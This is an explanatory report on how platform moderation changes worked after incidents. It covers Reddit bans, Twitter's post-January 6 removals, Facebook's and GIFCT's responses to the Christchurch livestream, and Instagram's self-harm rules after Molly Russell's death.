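Di Lizia and Shevchenko, economists at the University of Warwick, avoided this problem by ignoring everything people wrote in banned forums. They studied a much larger ban, which also followed a public outcry. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, moderators of some of Reddit's biggest subreddits called on the company to act against offensive ones. On 29 June Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits. It did not suspend their members, so the researchers could follow their later activity.

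The researchers identified 189,000 users who had commented in the larger banned forums between January and March, and compared them with other users across some 1.8 billion comments. After the ban, the slurs these users posted elsewhere on Reddit fell by about 20% relative to everyone else. Most of the effect remained when the researchers compared people commenting in the same thread, so moves to politer forums or stricter moderation of whole threads can't account for it. Users of similar forums that Reddit had not banned showed no such fall.

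This is the best evidence so far that closing a forum changes how its members behave elsewhere, though the effect is much smaller than the one from 2015. Oddly, people who had spent most of their time in the banned forums changed about as much as people who had only dropped in. If the forums had been making their members more abusive, one would expect the heaviest users to change most. Di Lizia and Shevchenko infer that whether people were exposed matters more than how much, which is possible, but the result would be more convincing if heavier users had changed more. A list of slurs also misses new code words and hateful comments that contain no slurs.

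The 2020 ban did not drive people away. *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of how users reacted when Reddit forced several mobile apps to close, cites earlier work in which around 15% of those affected by the ban left for good. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison group, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that other users left at much the same rate. The most committed members of the banned forums wrote roughly 5% to 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit than before, and the increase came from members of left-wing forums.

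A newer dataset shows why the comparison group matters. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of 339,000 users for three months before and after each of 25 interventions by Reddit or its volunteer moderators. Activity fell after nearly all of them, but the dataset includes only people who had posted at least ten times in the affected forum during the three months before the intervention. Some recently active people always lose interest, so activity in such a group would tend to fall anyway. Cerulli and colleagues say that drawing causal conclusions from their data would require control groups. One exception to the decline was r/ChapoTrapHouse, the largest left-wing forum in the 2020 ban. Its members commented slightly more elsewhere on Reddit after it closed, as one would expect from Di Lizia and Shevchenko's results.

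### Communities that moved

Studies confined to Reddit cannot settle whether restricting a community just moves its activity to another site. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two Reddit communities to the websites they set up. r/The_Donald was a forum for Trump supporters, and r/Incels was for men who call themselves "involuntary celibates" and blame their looks for it. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. It stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020, eight months after putting the forum behind a warning page because of violent comments. The moderators had used those months to build and advertise a replacement.

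The researchers collected every post from 120 days before each move and 120 days after it. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, and measured the gap between the lines on the day itself:

| Daily figure | r/The_Donald, before and after | r/Incels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 → 12,230 | 4,840 → 2,190 |
| Active users | 7,590 → 2,820 | 960 → 180 |
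| New users | 215 → 137 | 225 → 10 |

Both communities shrank a lot and recruited fewer people. Posts per person rose, which raised the worry that the ban had made the remaining members more active. The researchers matched usernames to follow 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels, and found that on average they posted less than they had on Reddit. Posts per person had risen because the most active members were the ones who moved.

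Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also divided these people by how much they had posted before. After the move, the most active quarter posted about a quarter as much as before, while the least active at least doubled their posting. This adds less reassurance about the hard core than the researchers suggest, because regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the move had affected nobody.

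Among r/The_Donald posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share that Google's Perspective classifier rated as toxic rose by 42% after the move, relative to its earlier average. Users whom the researchers could follow across the move also became more toxic, so the departure of less toxic users doesn't fully explain the rise. The incel site showed no significant change in toxicity. Since r/The_Donald's posts fell by more than half, the total number of toxic posts about its targets must have fallen by at least a third. Post counts don't show whether a smaller and angrier community is less dangerous.

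This study compared each community only with its own earlier trend, not with communities that stayed on Reddit. George Floyd's death, three months after r/The_Donald moved, caused a surge in posting, but the main results held when the researchers left out the weeks after his death. They could not see people who had gone to sites other than the communities' new ones. The two communities studied also had organised leaders, so they may not be typical.

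The Voat data in Cerulli and colleagues' collection support the same conclusion. They matched 991 members of r/fatpeoplehate to accounts with the same names on Voat. These people wrote about 112,000 comments in the subreddit in the three months before the ban, but 39,000 in its Voat replacement in the three months after. For 533 members of the QAnon forum r/greatawakening, the number fell from 57,000 to 16,000. These counts cover only people who moved, so the drop across all former members was larger. In 2017 Chandrasekharan and colleagues worried that Reddit had merely made its worst users "someone else's problem" and that the internet was no less hateful. That now looks too pessimistic, at least about the volume of posts.

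The circumstances of a ban affect how much activity moves. Voat was tiny when r/fatpeoplehate's members arrived in 2015, but by 2018 it had a larger user base and several QAnon communities that newcomers could join. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reports that some of those users later moved again, to a site called Poal, and warns against treating talk about an alternative site as evidence that people have gone there. After the 2020 ban, Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no report of a matching influx at Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative, but they did not track individuals across platforms.

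Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that platforms should ban such communities early, because a ban stops their growth and a smaller forum will produce a smaller successor. This is plausible, although Habib and Nithyanand found no sign that Reddit's sanctions worked less well when they followed press attention.

Another way to deal with displacement is to measure something that does not depend on any one platform. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examines 165 suspensions or bans of 101 influencers. Using difference-in-differences, it estimates that a year later Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and visits to their Wikipedia page 43% lower. The margins of error are wide (46% to 75% for Google, 24% to 57% for Wikipedia), but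 both exclude zero. Platforms tend to ban people at the height of their notoriety, when interest is likely to fall anyway, and the comparison may not have removed all of that effect. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that bans generally make people more famous.

### Twitter after the Capitol riot

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts in the days after the riot. Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and three other political scientists examined the effects in *Nature* in 2024, using a panel of about 550,000 American users matched to voter records. The matching largely excluded bots. They counted links to websites known for misinformation. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that the share of posts containing such links dropped sharply immediately after the removals.

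Some of this decline was inevitable, because Twitter had removed many of the worst offenders. But among the people it had not removed, those who had followed at least one of the banned accounts also shared less misinformation than before. They had previously shared more than the rest of the panel, and had now lost a source of posts to pass on. Others left Twitter voluntarily. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a summary from the University of California, Riverside, says that the panel contained about 650 people who shared QAnon material, and that only about 200 remained two weeks later.

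McCabe and colleagues said they could not reliably estimate the size of the removals' effect, because so much else was happening. The sharing of misinformation on Twitter fell immediately after the 2016 election, but after the 2020 election it stayed high until 6 January, while Trump disputed the result. The removals coincided with the end of that dispute, so some of the drop may have been the usual post-election decline, delayed by two months. Still, the drop was sudden, which suggests that the removals caused much of it.

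The panel has no data on other platforms. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the studies of migration and influencers, told Miller and Hendrix that the *Nature* paper was methodologically strong but that misinformation might have increased elsewhere as it fell on Twitter.

### From posts to violence

None of these researchers measured violence. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite earlier work finding that online hate contributes to hate crimes, so less abuse online could mean fewer attacks. But nobody knows how much abuse must fall to prevent one attack. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues said they could not tell whether it would be good or bad if a community posted half as much but each member became 10% more toxic.

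The methods that work for abuse are also hard to apply to violence. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could compare more than 22,000 members of r/fatpeoplehate with matched users, and each member wrote many posts. Mass attacks are so rare that even if a ban prevented several, the effect might not show up in the statistics, as the Poisson example suggests.

Companies could make their changes easier to evaluate by introducing them at different times in different places, or to a random share of users first. Facebook did something similar when it removed the leaders of hate organisations in stages. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko's summary, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) found that the leaders' audiences then saw and produced less hateful content. After a scandal, though, a company would struggle to explain why it was withholding a new protection from some users, so the changes that follow incidents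 are among the least likely to be properly tested.

Outside researchers have also lost much of the data that made these studies possible. In 2023, Reddit closed the public access that its main archive depended on, and Cerulli and colleagues describe a broader loss of access across platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. The entries give the type of violation and the action taken, but not the post or what the user did before and after, so researchers cannot use them to find out whether a decision had any effect.

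## What did platforms change after the Christchurch attack, and did it stop the next video?

After the Christchurch attack, Facebook restricted who could use its live video service and trained software to recognise a shooting filmed by the gunman. Facebook and other companies also set up an emergency procedure for sharing the digital fingerprints of attack videos. In the best-documented later case, the 2022 Buffalo shooting, the broadcast ended much sooner after the shooting began than in Christchurch and had far fewer live viewers. Copies of it still reached millions of people. Two gunmen who attacked a mosque in San Diego in 2026 named the Christchurch killer as a model.

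A platform can therefore get better at ending broadcasts without stopping copies or imitators. Within days of the attack, Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* objected that much of the commentary treated the live broadcast and the later recordings as one problem. The two need different remedies because someone has to spot a live attack without having seen it before, whereas software can compare a recording with a known original.

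### Facebook's account of 15 March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He streamed part of the attack on Facebook from a camera on his helmet. Two Facebook executives published the company's account of what happened. Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* appeared three days after the attack, and Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* appeared two days after that.

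The broadcast lasted 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, including the live ones.

That first report also went into a slower queue. Facebook prioritized reports about videos that were still live. It had recently begun prioritizing reports about broadcasts that had just ended, but only when the user reported them for suicide. The person who reported the Christchurch video chose a different reason.

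The recording had already escaped. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of 8chan, an unmoderated message board, had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Over the next 24 hours people uploaded, or tried to upload, about 1.5 million copies to Facebook, an average of 17 every second. Facebook's software blocked more than 1.2 million of them before they appeared, and the company removed roughly 300,000 afterwards. (Some later accounts, including Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator, add the 1.2 million to the 1.5 million, but the larger figure already includes the smaller.)

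By these figures, Facebook blocked about four in five copies at upload. The true share must have been lower, because the company could count only the copies it found. Facebook also did not publish how many people watched the 300,000 copies that got through or how long those copies stayed up, which Just Security asked for. The 4,000 views are for the original video alone, so they don't show how many people saw the attack on Facebook.

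### Why the software failed

Facebook's classifier for graphic violence gave the broadcast a fairly low score, according to a June 2019 internal document leaked by Frances Haugen and described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*. Rosen explained that a classifier needs many thousands of examples to learn from, and that Facebook had very few of this kind because such attacks are rare. A shooting filmed from the gunman's point of view also looks a lot like the video games that many people stream. If the software flagged thousands of games, reviewers could miss the one real attack among them.

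Hash matching could not help during the broadcast. It should have worked well once Facebook had the original, but people kept changing the video, many of them without meaning to defeat the software. Some filmed a television or computer screen with their phones, others recorded their own screens, and websites hoping for traffic re-cut the footage into new formats. A smaller group edited it to evade detection. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It began matching soundtracks as well, to catch versions in which only the picture had changed.

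The company had been much more successful against Islamic State propaganda. Rosen said this was because mainstream news organisations did not rebroadcast those videos and ordinary users seldom reshared them. Television channels and news sites did show the Christchurch footage, and some people shared it to condemn the killer or out of curiosity. Hash matching had worked against a small, committed group distributing fairly uniform files, but after Christchurch a large crowd shared hundreds of different ones.

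### The changes to Facebook Live

In May 2019 Facebook introduced a "one strike" rule for live video. Until then it had removed posts that broke its rules but generally suspended people only if they kept offending, or in rare cases for a single extreme violation. Under the new rule, anyone who broke one of the company's most serious rules even once, anywhere on Facebook, lost access to live streaming for a set period, such as 30 days. *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (Rosen, 2019) gives the example of someone who shares a link to a terrorist group's statement without context.

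The rule closed a gap. According to the internal document, Facebook had not limited live streaming even for accounts that its own staff had flagged as possible terrorists. But the rule affects only people Facebook has already caught, so it can't stop someone whose first detected offence is the attack itself. In its public statements about the attack, Facebook did not indicate that the Christchurch gunman had an earlier violation that would have triggered the rule.

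The company also tried to fix the classifier. To make up for the shortage of real examples, it collected police and body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational shooting and simulations. Its systems had previously needed about five minutes of a broadcast to detect violence, but Gizmodo reported that after this work they could flag footage of a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

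That would be a huge improvement, but it describes only how quickly the software raises an alarm when it does so. Judging the classifier also requires knowing how many attacks it misses and how many innocent videos it flags. Gizmodo listed three broadcasts that Facebook's systems failed to catch. Two showed shootings in 2020. One victim was David Dorn, a retired police chief, and the other was a woman whose boyfriend streamed the shooting. The third was a bomb threat that a far-right extremist broadcast for hours in August 2021. Three known failures do not give a miss rate, but the two shootings are more worrying than the bomb threat, which software trained to recognise shootings could hardly have been expected to catch.

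Facebook also let users report violence or terrorism in a live video with one click instead of several, and Rosen promised to review which kinds of report got fast treatment. These changes might have brought the first Christchurch report to a reviewer sooner, but they would not have shortened the broadcast, because nobody watching it live tried to report it. Facebook gave $7.5 million to researchers at three American universities to study how to detect altered images, video and audio, and how to distinguish people who deliberately manipulate them from people who share them without knowing they are altered.

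### Why Facebook rejected a broadcast delay

Television stations often delay live programmes by a few seconds so that a producer can cut unacceptable material before it airs. After Christchurch, some people suggested that Facebook do the same. Rosen rejected the idea, saying that a delay would not help because Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, and that it would slow down the user reports that alert reviewers and, sometimes, the police to a video.

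The argument about reports is weak for Christchurch, where the first report came 29 minutes after the stream began and an extra half-minute would have made little difference. The argument about volume is stronger, because a delay helps only if someone or something checks the video in the meantime. A television producer watches one programme, but no company could employ enough people to watch millions of streams, so a classifier would have to do it. Just Security doubted that automated review could reliably catch violence within seconds or even minutes, and added that authoritarian governments might demand that companies use the delay to silence dissidents.

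A classifier for such a rare event runs into what statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose that people start five million live streams a day and that ten attacks a year appear among them. Suppose also that the classifier catches every attack and wrongly flags only one innocent stream in 10,000. (These numbers are invented, but they fit Rosen's "millions".) Such a classifier would be right about 99.99% of innocent streams. It would still raise 5,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 500 false alarms a day, or 182,500 a year, against ten real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real would be

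10 ÷ (10 + 182,500) ≈ 0.005%,

or about one in 18,000. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Innocent streams wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | False alarms for each real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 182,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 18,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 1,825 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | about 183 |

For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent stream in 180 million.

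Detection could still work. If a reviewer needed a minute for each alarm, 500 alarms a day would take a little over eight hours, a small load for a company that had about 15,000 reviewers in 2019. But a reviewer would see thousands of video games and hunting trips for every murder, and would have to recognise the murder at once. Cutting off flagged streams automatically would be faster, but it would interrupt 500 innocent people a day, some of whom might be filming something important, as the witness to Philando Castile's shooting was.

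Facebook's old classifier gave the Christchurch video a low score, so catching it with that classifier would have required lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Better training data helps because it can raise the scores of real attacks without raising the scores of other videos.

A platform could also delay only the streams its software flags, perhaps for a minute, while a person checks them, a compromise that neither Rosen nor Just Security discussed. With the error rate in the example, that would inconvenience one broadcaster in 10,000. It would work only if the classifier flagged an attack in its first seconds. Facebook's could not do this in March 2019 but reportedly could by June, for at least some footage.

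### Sharing fingerprints between companies

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes. When one member identifies a terrorist video, the others can use its hash to look for copies. After Christchurch, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to the database. In the months that followed, GIFCT became an independent organisation with its own staff and drew up a procedure for emergencies, the Content Incident Protocol.

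GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* applied only to video of a real terrorist, extremist or mass-violence attack, streamed or recorded by the attacker or an accomplice. The video had to show murder or attempted murder, and it had to be spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it was bound to reach them. When GIFCT activates the protocol, it alerts all its members, invites them to add hashes of the material, and informs the government of the country concerned. Each company still decides under its own rules what to remove. GIFCT revised its categories in September 2025 and now calls this kind of emergency a Perpetrator Content Incident.

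The system has two built-in weaknesses. First, only members can use the database, and in September 2022 there were just 19. Applicants must meet conditions such as publishing regular transparency reports and handling user appeals, which the sites most attractive to extremists are unlikely to want to do. Second, if one company wrongly adds an innocent video, every member that relies on the database may remove it.

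Around the time of the one-strike rule, the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments for governments and online services. The Call is voluntary, unlike the law Australia hurriedly passed after the attack. Companies pledged to take "specific measures seeking to prevent the upload" of terrorist content, as quoted in Tech Transparency Project's *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook*. A company could keep that promise without preventing any uploads, so nobody can say whether the pledge as a whole has worked. The Call's most concrete product was a crisis protocol defining what counts as a crisis and what governments and companies should each do. GIFCT designed its own procedure to work alongside that protocol.

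### How quickly later broadcasts ended

The first serious test came on 9 October 2019, within seven months of Christchurch, when a gunman attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in Halle, Germany. He streamed the attack on Twitch, a live video service popular with gamers, so Facebook's new rule and classifier did not cover it.

On 14 May 2022, an 18-year-old killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He also streamed on Twitch, for up to 25 minutes, but the shooting started only near the end. On 18 May 2026, two teenagers killed three men at a mosque in San Diego. They were on a video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, rather than a public streaming service. One person on the call appears to have pointed a second phone at the screen so that somebody on Discord, a chat service, could watch too.

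| Attack | Service | Known audience | How the broadcast ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Facebook | Fewer than 200 live, 4,000 before removal | The gunman's stream ended after 17 minutes |
| Halle, October 2019 | Twitch | About 2,200 before removal, mostly for the recording | Twitch did not cut it off, but removed the recording afterwards |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | Twitch | 28 or fewer live | Twitch cut it within two minutes of the first shots |
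| San Diego, May 2026 | Signal | At least three live | It continued until both attackers were dead |

Twitch's quick response to the Buffalo attack is the clearest sign of progress. Twitch told Ofcom that it combines automatic detection with round-the-clock reviewers and urgent handling of user reports, so it is uncertain which of these caught the stream. The audience was small partly because the attacker sent out the link only shortly before he set off. Twitch's speed is also little evidence of whether Facebook's changes worked. The closest test of those changes came in September 2022, when a man used Facebook Live to broadcast part of a series of shootings in Memphis that killed four people. Three years of changes had not stopped attackers from using the service, but Ofcom did not record how quickly Facebook responded.

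The Buffalo attacker's diary shows that he first considered Facebook, which the Christchurch gunman had used. He chose Twitch because he thought only older people used Facebook and because Twitch let people watch without an account. Neither reason involved the one-strike rule. YouTube, by contrast, required users to have at least 50 subscribers, or 1,000 if they were under 18, before they could stream from a phone. Ofcom encouraged other platforms to consider similar limits. These would stop someone who opens an account on the morning of an attack, but the Buffalo attacker planned his for months and could have spent some of that time collecting subscribers.

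Such restrictions may eventually push people toward encrypted video calls, like the Signal call on which viewers watched the San Diego attack. Signal's encryption prevents the company from seeing or hearing its users' calls, so it could not have run a classifier on this one. Only the viewers could have raised the alarm. CBS News reported in *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* that a person on Discord twice urged another viewer to have someone call the police, but CBS could not establish whether anybody did. In August, prosecutors in North Carolina charged a 17-year-old girl with murder for aiding and abetting the attack. They accused her of recording the stream and distributing it along with the attackers' writings, according to Associated Press' *DA says a teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream* (2026).

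### How far copies spread

Someone recorded the Buffalo stream in the short time it showed the killings, and millions of people have seen the footage since. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* reported that New York's attorney general concluded even so short a video was enough to spread widely and inspire future shooters. Ending a broadcast within two minutes of the first shots limits how much of the killing people can record, but it does much less to limit the number of copies, because people can copy one recording many times.

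GIFCT activated its protocol about two hours after the attack. Over the next day or so, its members added around 870 items to the database (740 images and 130 videos). But the video spread mainly through small file-sharing sites that did not belong to GIFCT. People uploaded it there and posted links on the large platforms. Facebook told Ofcom that most of what circulated on its services was links like these. GIFCT did not hash web addresses at the time, so its members had no easy way to track the links. Within five days, Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with smaller sites, had found 105 distinct copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms.

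In its summary, Ofcom credited GIFCT, the Christchurch Call and similar schemes with a notable effect on the spread of attack videos since 2019, relying largely on interviews with experts. But when it compared the Buffalo and Memphis attacks, it found that the Buffalo footage had spread much further, even though GIFCT had activated the protocol both times. It concluded that the industry's response seemed to have played very little part in the difference. The Buffalo attacker had an ideology with eager followers, and the Memphis gunman apparently did not. The comparison shows that a video's failure to spread is poor evidence that the protocol worked, but it doesn't show that the protocol is useless, since the Buffalo footage might have spread far more without it.

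An outside count offers some support for the view that the changes helped. Squire, in *Digital Threat Report*, used commercial matching software to look for the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo videos on more than 20 platforms over five years. It found at least 15,000 copies or adaptations, of which 12,246 were Christchurch videos posted on the day of that attack. The two later attacks seem to have produced far fewer copies on mainstream sites. Better blocking could explain the difference, but so could less public interest in attacks that killed fewer people. The software also found only a small share of the copies, since Facebook alone had removed some 300,000 copies of the Christchurch video after they went up.

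Old copies are hard to remove entirely. A year after the Christchurch attack, Tech Transparency Project still found eight versions of the video on Facebook, which had by then removed 4.5 million pieces of related content. Two of the eight were behind a warning screen that users could click through, so Facebook had flagged them as violent but left them up. Eight is a small number compared with what Facebook removed, but nobody knows how many others the researchers missed.

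On other platforms, the outcome depended more on whether the company was willing to act. The video site Vimeo removed copies within days of Squire reporting them. X, formerly Twitter, took 17 days to reply about 13 videos of the three massacres, and said none of them broke its rules. It removed 12 of them after Squire's organisation asked for comment for an article. Matching technology had little to do with that delay, since X already had the links.

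The time GIFCT takes to activate its response still varies. In San Diego, police received the emergency call at 11:43 a.m., according to 10News, and GIFCT activated its response more than 20 hours later (GIFCT, 2026). Its members then added about 110 items in two days. On 21 October 2026, a 16-year-old attacked a teacher with an axe at a school in Kuching, Malaysia, at about 7:50 a.m. and livestreamed it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian teen arrested after livestreaming alleged axe attack on teacher* (2026). GIFCT activated its response about 13 hours later, and its members added about 826 items in 31 hours, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026).

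These delays were longer than Buffalo's two hours, but the companies may not have been idle. GIFCT was already in touch with its members before each activation, and it can activate the procedure only once the material is spreading, which may take a while after a private call such as San Diego's. The number of items, like any count of removals, is a poor measure of success. Morden (2026) reported in *MCMC probes livestream of alleged teacher attack in Sarawak* that Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating the Kuching stream and that a minister had criticised platforms for failing to curb broadcasts of violence.

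Copies of attack videos also hurt people who don't look for them. New Zealand officials told Ofcom that after the Buffalo attack, survivors of the Christchurch attack received videos of both massacres with hateful messages.

### Whether others imitated the attack

Copycat attacks began before platforms had made most of their changes. Six weeks after Christchurch, a gunman attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, and tried to broadcast it on Facebook, but the stream malfunctioned. Squire counts the attacks in El Paso that August and in Halle that October among those Christchurch inspired. The Buffalo attacker openly imitated Christchurch, copying large parts of the manifesto and wearing a similar helmet camera. According to his diary, he first saw the Christchurch footage on 4chan, a message board known for extremist content, so better matching on Facebook would not have prevented that.

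The San Diego attackers were 17 and 18, so they were about ten or eleven at the time of the Christchurch attack. They seem to have called themselves the "sons" of its perpetrator. He had become a hero to them even though platforms had been removing the video for seven years. Removal may still have prevented other attacks by making the footage harder to stumble on, but there are no countries or years in which platforms left it up to compare against.

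The only long-running count of attacks with material made by the attacker comes from GIFCT's own log, and that count has risen sharply. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 13 activations for such material from March 2019 to the end of 2025, about two a year, and then ten between January and early November 2026. Six of those ten fell between 14 September and 21 October, in Croatia, the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. If the average had stayed at two a year, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in 10,000, assuming a Poisson distribution.

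Some of the increase could still come from how GIFCT counts. It changed its categories in September 2025, it may now respond to smaller attacks, and its larger membership may notice more incidents. Its log also does not separate live broadcasts from recordings, and it covers attacks with different motives. But the figures are not evidence that the changes made after Christchurch have discouraged attackers from filming themselves, and the cluster in the autumn of 2026 looks more like copying than coincidence.

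The material that attackers imitate has also changed. *TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom* (2026), from the American campaign group GPAHE, describes an online subculture that celebrates mass killers in memes, edited clips and AI-generated videos, and links it to a growing number of plots and attacks, many of them by teenagers. Squire had already found videos that rebuilt the scene of an attack in games such as Roblox, where players build their own worlds, and added the original audio. GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026) reported that TikTok removed 37 videos and seven accounts in October 2026 after complaints from outside groups. The videos included re-creations of mass shootings made in another game, BONELAB. A re-creation need not contain any frames of the original footage, so the hashes that companies have shared since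 2019 cannot detect it.

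## What did platforms change after teenagers' deaths, and are teenagers safer?

Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm in 2019, after the death of a British teenager, Molly Russell, became national news. It has since moved teenagers to more restricted accounts. The most explicit posts seem to have become harder to find there. But as late as 2025, Instagram could still fill a teenager's feed with bleak videos once she had shown interest in them, and nobody has shown that fewer teenagers now hurt themselves.

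Platforms could match copies of the Christchurch video to the original, but posts about self-harm have no single original, and their effect depends on who sees them and how often. LSE's *Coroner finds social media contributed to 14-year-old Molly Russell’s death* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of a young person looking at the night sky, with a caption about wanting to join the stars. Most people would see it as harmless, but among dozens of similar posts it could suggest an interest in self-harm.

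### From a death to a ban

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north London, died on 21 November 2017. Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm more than fourteen months later, after her father, Ian Russell, said publicly that she had seen such images there. By early February 2019, Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, was threatening technology companies with legislation.

On 4 February, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, at first promised only to train staff to spot self-harm images and to put the images behind "sensitivity screens" (Fortune, 2019). *Instagram curbs self-harm posts after teen suicide* (Chapman and Zaks, 2019) reported that three days later he met Hancock and the company announced a ban. Mosseri credited a review with outside experts, who may well have persuaded him, but the timing suggests that Hancock's threat did too.

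Instagram had always prohibited posts that encouraged suicide or self-harm, but it had allowed people to show their own injuries because experts had advised that admitting to self-harm helps people get support. Mosseri (2019) withdrew that permission for graphic images in *Changes We're Making to Do More*. Milder posts, such as pictures of healed scars, could stay up, but Instagram would no longer recommend them or show them in search results or on hashtag pages. On paper, then, the 2019 rules covered recommendations of self-harm posts, but not posts that were merely despairing.

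That October the company extended the ban to drawings, memes and scenes from films or comics that showed self-harm graphically, and to images of methods. Mosseri (2019) said in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* that Instagram had removed, hidden or screened more than 834,000 items in the three months after the first change, twice as many as before. Its software found over 77% of them before anyone reported them. Part of the increase probably just reflects the wider rules.

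### The inquest

The September 2022 inquest into Molly's death produced the fullest evidence about what she had seen. In her last six months she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, and 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*. That is about 13%, or nearly twelve a day. Pinterest, where she also collected such images, had sent her emails with titles like "10 depression pins you might like".

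These figures don't show how much of the material Instagram chose for her. Campaign Asia reported that police found Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to Molly, of which 34 (7%) had sad or depressive content. Following even a few such accounts can bring in many posts.

Pinterest's representative admitted the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, by contrast, said most of the Instagram posts shown to the court were safe, though she conceded that at least two had broken the rules and apologised for them. A child psychiatrist who reviewed the material told the court he had slept badly for weeks afterwards.

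The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that the material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He also criticised the platforms' algorithms, which had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, gives his conclusion at length. He reached a careful judgement about one girl after two weeks of evidence, and did not estimate how many other teenagers such posts have harmed.

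The coroner's criticism went well beyond graphic images, the main focus of Instagram's response in 2019. Meta had Molly's account data all along, but it took until August 2022, less than a month before the inquest, to give her family more than 1,200 of the posts she had engaged with. Journalists and ministers in 2019 therefore knew much more about the worst pictures than about the number of sad ones.

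In October 2022 Walker sent a formal report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat and Twitter. According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), he asked the government to consider separate platforms for children and adults, age checks, controls for parents and the use of algorithms to select content. All five recipients replied. Recipients must reply within 56 days but don't have to do what the coroner suggests.

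### Teen Accounts

Meta's largest change for teenagers came in September 2024, shortly before a US House committee considered a child safety bill. Instagram began placing users under 18 in Teen Accounts, which are private by default, limit who can message the user, and apply the strictest filter on sensitive content. They also mute notifications overnight and show a reminder to leave the app after an hour of use each day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

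Some outside researchers have tested these protections by opening accounts in fictional teenagers' names and recording what Instagram recommends. Others have tried to make each of the company's listed safety tools fail.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that Molly's family set up, used the first method in *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). Its researchers registered accounts as a 15-year-old British girl and spent months looking at posts with hashtags linked to suicide, self-harm and depression. Then, in May and June 2025, they watched 300 Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the order the app recommended them. They had done something similar in 2023, before Teen Accounts existed.

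| Share of posts that | Reels, 2023 | Reels, 2025 | Hashtag posts, 2023 | Hashtag posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% | 13% | 5% |
| referred to suicide methods | 14% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 55% | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| met any of the charity's criteria for harm | 99% | 97% | 48% | 47% |

The 97% figure made headlines, but most of those videos counted as harmful because they expressed intense misery or hopelessness, which the charity considers damaging in large numbers. The researchers had also steered the algorithm's recommendations, and they said that their feed did not represent what a typical child with these interests would see. Meta rejected the findings and called the method limited. Still, Instagram knew that the account belonged to a 15-year-old who kept looking at posts about suicide,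 and it kept recommending more.

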